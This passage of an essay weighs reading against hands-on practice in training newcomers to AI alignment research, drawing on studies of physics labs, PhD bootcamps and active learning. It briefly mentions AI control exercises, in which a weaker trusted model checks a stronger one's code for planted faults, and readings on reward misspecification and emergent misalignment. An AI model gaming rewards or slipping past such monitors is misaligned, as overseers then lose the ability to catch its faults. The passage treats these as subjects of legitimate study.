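The closest parallel to reimplementation in ordinary education is the laboratory course in which students repeat an experiment with a known result. Holmes, Olsen and colleagues (2017), in *Value added or misattributed?*, studied nine introductory physics lab courses at three American universities, including a highly selective private one. All nine were optional additions to a lecture course and aimed to reinforce what the lectures taught.

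Students who chose the labs tended to be better at physics anyway, so comparing exam marks directly would have made the labs look useful. Holmes and colleagues instead divided each final exam into questions on topics the labs had covered and questions on other topics. They calculated each student's score on the first set minus the score on the second, then compared the averages:

lab benefit = average difference for lab students − average difference for other students.

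Suppose lab students average 78 per cent on lab topics and 74 per cent on the rest, and other students average 70 and 66 per cent. The lab students score eight points higher on both sets of topics, but each group scores four points higher on lab topics than on the rest, so the lab benefit is zero.

Across all nine courses, the estimated benefit of the labs was 0.24 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.67. The true benefit is very unlikely to be above two points, for courses that took two or three hours a week. Holmes and colleagues also checked whether the labs had helped with concepts rather than calculations. In the six courses for which they had the exam details, they found a benefit of −0.62 points, with a standard error of 1.58. They found no reliable benefit on midterm exams either, which students took sooner after the labs.

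Holmes and colleagues attribute the result to what students do in such labs. They follow instructions on what data to collect with unfamiliar equipment, how to analyse it and how to write it up. Students can complete the experiment while hardly thinking about the physics that was central to the instructor's thinking when designing it. ARENA's exercises carry the same risk, because a participant can fill in a function from the hints until the test passes without asking why anyone would want to measure the quantity it computes.

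Bootcamp exercises differ from these labs in useful ways. Participants write the method themselves instead of operating someone else's apparatus, and when a test fails, they have to find out what they misunderstood. The exercises also make up most of the course, whereas the physics students had already learned the material in lectures and problem classes. The result is a reason to doubt that repeating an experiment automatically teaches the ideas behind it, but it doesn't rule out that people learn about transformers by writing one.

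Lecture exams also can't show whether labs teach people to experiment. Holmes and colleagues cite research in which labs designed for that purpose improved students' ability to evaluate data and models, deal with uncertainty and design experiments. In two surveys of almost 5,000 students at 67 institutions, students' views of experimental physics became less expert-like in closely guided labs than in labs with some open-ended work. They also became less expert-like in labs that aimed to reinforce concepts than in labs that aimed to teach skills.

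They advised giving students time and a reason to troubleshoot and revise, such as by spreading one experiment over several weeks, and assessing how well students worked more than what result they got. They were less sure that entirely open-ended projects would succeed, especially in large classes. A typical ARENA exercise leaves little room for such revision, since participants stop when their output matches the solution. They could continue by changing the corruption method and, if the new plot conflicts with the old one, deciding which to believe.

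### Short intensive courses for doctoral students

American universities run research bootcamps for new doctoral students, lasting from two days to two weeks, and "bridge" programmes of four to eight weeks. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 life-science students from 53 institutions for two years. Forty-eight had attended one of these programmes, most often to learn data analysis, programming, experimental design or academic writing.

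Feldon and colleagues measured several skills close to research judgment. Students submitted a research proposal or report before their doctorate and after each of the first two years. Two experts with doctorates scored each one without knowing who had written it. They rated, among other things, how well the student framed a testable hypothesis, designed the experiment, based conclusions on data and identified limitations. The study also counted publications and asked students about their confidence and their place in the research community.

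The study made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a programme and students who hadn't. Chance alone would produce about six differences below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Two differences fell below it in one version of the analysis and four in another, all favouring the students who had not attended. None remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The study could have missed a moderate benefit on any single skill. With 48 students who attended and 246 who did not, the smallest difference that one comparison would be likely to detect is about 0.44 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for a trial at ARENA. The students were also not randomly assigned, although Feldon and colleagues accounted for earlier research experience and some demographic differences. The study would still have been likely to detect a large benefit across many skills.

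Everyone in the study also went on to a year or two of full-time doctoral training, which may have let the others catch up. Many ARENA participants won't get such training, so a bootcamp could make a more lasting difference to them. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who expects a few intensive weeks to improve how people frame and test research questions.

Feldon and colleagues suggest two reasons for it that matter for course design. One is that people remember more when they spread out their study. In an earlier experiment they cite, first-year students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who took the same course, with the same materials and activities, in eight weeks. TARA's 14 Saturdays may therefore be a better schedule for ARENA's material than five full weeks, though they leave less time for lunch with researchers.

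The other reason is the order in which research skills develop. In earlier work, graduate students improved little at experimental design and data analysis until they could use the research literature to frame a question and turn it into a testable hypothesis. If newcomers to alignment develop the same way, those who have read too little may not benefit much from a week on designing evaluations. But a later study of bioscience doctoral students concluded that explicit training in experimental design matters early in the degree, so this isn't a reason to put off experiments for long.

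### Felt learning and measured learning

Earlier studies found that students were very satisfied with these doctoral bootcamps. Feldon and colleagues think participants mistake the intensity of the experience for its effectiveness. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues directly tested whether students in a Harvard physics course could tell how much they had learned.

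The researchers randomly assigned 149 students to two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture and filled in solutions as the instructor worked through them, while the other tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor gave the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both groups used identical handouts. After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

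In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the design with 146 second-year medical students, who discussed clinical cases in teams or heard an instructor talk through them.

| Effect of the active class | Test score | Feeling of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics students | +0.46 standard deviations | −0.56 |
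| Medical students | +0.27 standard deviations | +0.56 |

The physics students learned more from the active class but felt they had learned less. Of the 17 students Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration or confusion. The students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. Those who knew more physics beforehand were somewhat better at judging how much they had learned.

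The medical students learned more and felt that they had. They had already worked in teams during their first year, so the format may have seemed less strange. Most of the benefit went to students with below-average grades, while the effect on the upper half was close to zero (0.05). Results from ordinary courses look more like Harvard's. According to *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little. Kirschner and colleagues report that weaker students who chose a less guided version of a course tended to enjoy it although they learned less.

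Satisfaction can therefore rise or fall when learning improves. An organiser who kept the class with the better ratings would have kept the less effective class at Harvard but the more effective one at the medical school. ARENA and BlueDot can see from the ratings they collect that an explanation was confusing or a lecture too fast, but not whether participants would have learned more from a clearer explanation or from struggling a little longer.

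Deslauriers and colleagues found that a short explanation can make students more willing to struggle. At the start of another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that a smooth lecture can create a false sense of learning. By the end of the semester, more than 65 per cent of students said their opinion of active learning had improved significantly. The researchers also recommend an early test, so students can compare how much they know with how much they thought they knew. A twelve-question test at the end of a bootcamp day or a survey-course unit would take about as long as a feedback form.

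### How much of this concerns judgment

Most of these researchers tested whether students knew some physics or mathematics and could use it. Tests of whether students can judge research are rarer. The findings on worked examples should carry over well to much of a bootcamp, because leaving the minimum out of PPO's clipped objective is an error no matter how young the field is. The findings on trying a problem first should carry over to concepts such as superposition.

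One team of physicists built a test of critical thinking for lab courses because few assessments of those courses existed. *Quantifying critical thinking* (2019) defines critical thinking as the way people use data and evidence to decide what to trust and what to do, which is close to tactical judgment. The test covers how students make sense of data, variability, models and experimental methods. In *Assessment of critical thinking in physics labs*, Walsh, Quinn and Holmes (2018) checked it on 2,681 responses from students at 12 institutions. An alignment course could write its own version using two conflicting interpretability results and give it to participants before and after the course.

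Some evidence also suggests that beginners can learn to criticise research from examples. In a classroom experiment cited by Hmelo-Silver and colleagues, 12- and 13-year-olds argued about how to interpret scientific studies. Pupils whose classes also saw examples of children and scientists discussing the strengths and weaknesses of a study's methods made more progress than those who only argued. This is the worked-example effect applied to criticism, and a survey course could easily use it. A facilitator could show the group, step by step, how a researcher looks for weak points in one debate experiment, then ask them to do the same with another.

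The meta-analysis's exception for general skills supports the same approach. Students left to experiment often try to produce a good outcome instead of finding out what caused it, and the task gives them no sign that this is a mistake. Bootcamp participants can do the same, for example by adjusting a training run until the reward goes up without learning which change was responsible. They won't discover the mistake from a passing test, so an instructor probably has to correct them.

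Practice and instruction both depend on someone knowing what good judgment looks like. The life scientists who scored proposals for Feldon and colleagues had trained with a detailed scoring guide and agreed closely with one another. In Baig and colleagues' study, two AI safety researchers preferred the same proposal barely more often than chance before they discussed it. The two studies measured agreement differently, but instructors would clearly find it harder to mark proposals in an alignment course than in a biology department. They could mark most reliably on questions that older sciences have already settled, such as whether a comparison is fair or a sample is large enough.

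Choosing a research agenda is less like anything these researchers measured. Even the life scientists' scoring guide covered how well students framed and tested a hypothesis, so a proposal could score well even if nobody needed the answer to its question. Worked examples are also riskier here, because their advantage is teaching the demonstrated solution quickly. If an instructor explains step by step why they chose interpretability over control, participants may learn to reach the same conclusion whether or not it is right.

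## How to order and combine reading and practice

Choosing a research agenda is harder to teach reliably than PPO, and course designers disagree about when newcomers should start thinking about which agenda to choose. Nanda postpones this for a couple of months, BlueDot puts it first, and ARENA once planned to spread it over the whole course.

### Nanda's stages and BlueDot's two courses

Nanda's plan, last updated in September 2025, is for people learning mechanistic interpretability, often on their own. The basics take at most a month, or about 200 working hours. Learners get several techniques working quickly instead of mastering one, and they alternate between papers and code. In one exercise, they make a steering vector by subtracting GPT-2's average internal values on 32 sad prompts from its average on 32 happy ones. Adding the vector while GPT-2 writes should make the text happier,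 and another language model rates whether it does. Learners have to try adding different amounts of the vector, because the result depends heavily on the amount.

For the next two to four weeks, learners do projects of one to five days each, which they needn't show to anyone. Nanda tells them to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can drop the problem after two or three dead ends. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what they did and what they would change. Later they work in sprints of one or two weeks, moving on after each one unless the project looks very promising.

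Nanda has learners practise choosing problems late, although research normally begins there. They start by exploring problems and testing their own explanations, because those skills get the fastest feedback. He tells them to mostly ignore research taste at first and work around not having it, for example by slightly extending a published paper or using a mentor's idea. They don't come up with their own ideas until the longer sprints, when they spend an hour writing down at least 20 and then look for the best.

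BlueDot's 30-hour survey leads to a project course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* lists this course as 25 hours, though its advice on AI-written code gives 30. Participants extend a paper or improve research code, and meet for an hour each week with about eight peers and an expert, who helps them narrow down their ideas but doesn't teach them to code. At the end they publish a blog post and a thread on X. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, which evaluates AI models, and fixed faults in a software library for interpretability research.

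The two BlueDot courses take 55 hours in total, little more than a quarter of the time Nanda allows for the basics. The sprint is about as long as one of his small projects. Someone who spent two to four weeks on two-day projects would finish five to ten of them, and would learn each time whether the question was a good choice for the time available. A BlueDot participant learns this only once, and knows from the start that the result will be public. Publishing helps people show employers what they can do, but it also gives them a reason to pick a safe project. But BlueDot's participants have compared several agendas before they choose a project, while Nanda's learners choose only among interpretability projects.

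### What became of ARENA's paired readings

After ARENA's second round in 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned readings for each week to match the code participants would write. While participants trained a language model on human preferences, they would read about reward misspecification, which means rewarding something other than what the developers want. They would also read about iterated distillation and amplification. In that proposal, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model, and developers train a new model to give similar answers directly, then repeat the process with copies of the new model.

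The idea was good because participants would have spent the day getting a model to earn more reward and then discussed whether that reward measured anything valuable.

In November 2023, ARENA promised applicants to its third round a better-structured reading programme with closer ties to the curriculum. It doesn't seem to have published an account of how the readings went. ARENA's report on the fourth round, in autumn 2024, lists the main changes since the third and doesn't mention a reading programme. By then, helping participants form their own views of agendas was no longer one of ARENA's success criteria. A year later, in *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants*, ARENA promised a short selection of required readings "designed to inform the coding exercises". Such readings prepare people to write the code but don't necessarily lead them to question the agenda behind it.

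Some of the alignment questions have returned as exercises. In the alignment science chapter that ARENA added in 2026, participants investigate emergent misalignment themselves, and they may well understand it better than if they had only read about it. But the exercises leave less time for discussion, since ARENA says some sets are too long to finish comfortably in a day.

MATS added reading for people who were already doing research. Former participants who reviewed the summer 2023 group's work found the group much better at writing concrete research plans than at explaining the theory of change behind those plans. The following winter, MATS offered weekly discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, each on one disagreement that affects which safety work should come first, with a reading list and suggested questions. The reviewers' finding is only an impression, but if doing research with experienced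 mentors left participants weak on theory of change, a one-week capstone is unlikely to do better.

ARENA also changed the order of its topics in 2025, moving reinforcement learning ahead of evaluations, and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either. But participants write code in both weeks, so this is poor evidence on whether reading should come before practice.

### How long to compare agendas before choosing one

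In a comment on Nanda's plan, a recent graduate who wanted to work on AI safety full-time asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research agenda. The graduate worried that everything learned afterwards would depend on that choice.

Nanda likes people to explore their options, but thinks learning some of the basics is one of the best ways to do it. Many people who apply to work with him at MATS are new to interpretability and spend a weekend on a small project. He expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do such work than a lot of reading would. He thinks trying things is less helpful for people whose main concern is theories of change rather than personal fit. He also thinks it's valuable to know the key recent papers in each area. In his experience, people often spend so long looking for the best thing to do that they never do anything.

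The graduate admitted to this habit. They described following links from article to article, each with different advice, and learning much less than by trying something.

Nanda's exception covers a large part of what the graduate had asked. A weekend of interpretability gives people little new evidence on whether the work would make AI safer, and they can't compare their fit for different agendas if they have tried only one. A rough budget for four agendas would be a 16-hour weekend project on each, plus three key papers on each at two hours a paper:

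4 × 16 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 64 + 24 = 88 hours.

Someone with a job could do that in a month, using weekends and a few evenings. That is enough time to rule out an agenda that rests on an assumption the person finds implausible, and the time limit prevents the endless reading that the graduate described.

### How each order goes wrong

People who start with reading may never stop. Every research agenda has critics, and they get replies, so a conscientious reader always has a reason to put off choosing an agenda. Nanda often sees academically minded people spend months reading papers before they write any code.

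Others finish a survey course and don't know what to do next. The researcher who argued in 2026 that people need to have a research bet fail also described BlueDot graduates from a few years earlier who felt stuck after the introductory course and found it very hard to get into programmes such as MATS. A couple of people lost interest in AI safety because the early courses had made the path to research sound easier than it was. The researcher had the impression from people who took introductory courses in 2026 that the problem remained. This evidence comes from one person's conversations, and BlueDot's sprint now gives graduates a next step, though it lasts only 25 hours. Bootcamp participants can have the same difficulty. Some in ARENA's fourth round found the ending abrupt, so ARENA added careers talks and meetings with former participants to the capstone week.

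People who start with practice tend to become attached to whatever they practised. Olah observes that researchers often start on a problem more by circumstance than by deliberate choice, and then find it hard to leave. Nanda warns that beginners often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones.

The order of Nanda's plan adds to this risk. He leaves his advice on which interpretability topics were passing fads until after the small projects because he doesn't want beginners to worry about novelty. He suggests looking at more neglected areas, such as control and scalable oversight, only near the end, in a section on careers. A learner who takes the steps in order will by then have spent 300 to 400 hours on interpretability and would still be a beginner in the other areas.

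In a survey taken on the last day of ARENA's fifth round, one participant said, "I used to overthink theory of change", and now felt able to take up projects. This is progress for someone stuck in reading, but the participant may also have stopped asking a question that still needed an answer, and the survey doesn't show which happened. Another participant in that round reported "a bit more research taste" and valued talking about different research paths, which people can also do on a reading-based survey course.

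In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah advises people who know the theory but have no research experience to help with someone else's project. They learn what the work is like under less pressure than the person leading it, and can leave afterwards without giving up a project of their own. But it is hard to find a researcher who wants help from someone who has never run an experiment. One way to start without an invitation is to fix a bug in an open-source library, as some of BlueDot's participants did.

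Olah recommends that people attached to one direction set aside a week or two to read new research, talk to others and list the most promising alternatives. They then ask themselves what they would choose if they were starting from scratch, and repeat the exercise every year or two as needed. Beginners should probably do a shorter version more often, perhaps for a day after each course or long project, because they knew so little when they first chose. The exercise requires knowing some alternatives, so someone whose only training is a bootcamp may have trouble listing more than two and would have to do some of the reading first.

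### Engineers, students and theorists

The best order depends on the learner's background. A skilled engineer who knows only interpretability can run a good experiment but can't compare that agenda with others. Another month of exercises would mostly strengthen the engineer's existing skills and attachment to interpretability. A student who has read about every major agenda without ever running an experiment can explain why debate might fail but has no practice deciding whether a surprising plot came from a bug. Reading another critique of debate wouldn't help with that.

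Theorists, such as someone who wants to work out what it means for a system to have goals, are harder to advise. Shlegeris thought a bootcamp would be useful for them too, while Wentworth thinks that only years of technical study prepare people for the hardest problems. Both could be right. Theories of alignment often include assumptions about how trained networks behave, and someone who has built and trained a few is more likely to notice when an assumption is false. Five weeks isn't long enough to learn the mathematics for a better theory, but it is only about 2 per cent of a four-year course of study, so a theorist who agrees with Wentworth still has time for a bootcamp. They shouldn't judge their talent for theory by how quickly they progress there.

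### Two illustrative plans of 100 hours

These plans for the engineer and the student are illustrations. No trial has compared ways of dividing the time, and moving ten hours from one row to another could be just as sensible. Both plans spread the work over ten weeks, at ten hours a week, because people tend to remember more when they space out their study.

| Hours | Engineer who knows only interpretability | Well-read student who has run no experiments |
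|---|---|---|
| Reading and discussion | 40 | 10 |
| Reimplementation | 10 | 30 |
| Small open-ended projects | 35 | 45 |
| Written predictions | 15 | 15 |

The engineer's largest allocation is for reading, because the engineer knows too little about agendas other than interpretability. Redwood Research's reading list has less than eight hours of core reading for each of its four weekly topics, a reasonable guide to how long an introduction takes. The engineer can therefore spend 32 hours on control, scalable oversight, evaluations and agent foundations, with eight hours for each. Before reading each main proposal, the engineer spends fifteen minutes trying to solve the problem unaided, as in the experiments on practice before instruction. The other eight hours are for reading criticism of interpretability and writing a one-page comparison of all five agendas, which the engineer then discusses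 with someone who works on one of the other four.

Ten hours of reimplementation are enough because the engineer can already build and debug a model. The engineer should spend them reproducing a known experiment from an unfamiliar research agenda. In AI control, for instance, the engineer could use a weaker, trusted model to check programs written by a stronger one, and count how many planted faults the weaker model catches.

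The 35 project hours cover two 16-hour projects, each followed by a 90-minute review. Neither project should be on interpretability, so that the engineer gets some experience of open questions elsewhere and interpretability no longer feels like the only manageable agenda. One project could be part of someone else's research. If a project goes badly, the engineer's inexperience is a likelier explanation than a flaw in the agenda. The first project should start by the fourth week, even if some of the reading is unfinished.

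The engineer spends ten of the prediction hours on 40 published results, at fifteen minutes each, choosing between two possible outcomes before looking up the answer. Someone guessing at random would get 26 or more right only about 4 per cent of the time, so a score that high would be some evidence of skill. The engineer spends the other five hours on the five agendas, writing down for each what should happen within a year if the work is going well, and how likely that seems. These forecasts can't improve the engineer's judgment during the ten weeks, but having them in writing makes it harder to misremember a year later what the engineer predicted.

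The student starts with reimplementation, because projects would be slow and confusing without it. A student who can already program in Python could spend the 30 hours as follows: 14 on a small transformer, 6 on activation patching with both measures and both kinds of corruption, 4 on a linear probe tested on data from a new source, and 6 on an evaluation with a proper baseline. Nanda allows far more time for the basics, so in this shorter time the student learns only what the projects are likely to need. An AI assistant can explain ideas and criticise the student's explanations, but the student should write this code without its help.

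Projects take up almost half of the student's time because they give the student decisions to make, which reading can't. The student starts with three eight-hour projects on questions suggested by other people, expecting to throw the results away, and then chooses a question for a 16-hour project. A 75-minute review after each of the four projects brings the total to 45 hours. The last project should test a step in a theory of change that the student found convincing on paper. For example, if the student favours debate because true claims ought to be easier to defend, two small models could debate twenty questions with known answers, with a third as judge. Reading every transcript would show the student how hard it can be to tell why the judge was persuaded, though twenty questions are too few to show whether debate works.

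The student also predicts the result of each experiment before running it. Making 90 predictions at five minutes each takes seven and a half hours, and predicting 30 published results at fifteen minutes each takes another seven and a half. Ninety predictions are realistic in 40 hours of project work if the experiments are small, since the student would have to complete one about every 27 minutes. Wrong predictions are the most useful because the student then has to find out whether the code or the expectation was wrong.

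The remaining ten hours of reading are for papers the student needs for a project, read when the need arises. The limit is deliberately tight, because a well-read student who gets stuck will be tempted to go back to reading. If the ten hours are gone by the fourth week, the student should spend the next free evening on an unfinished experiment.
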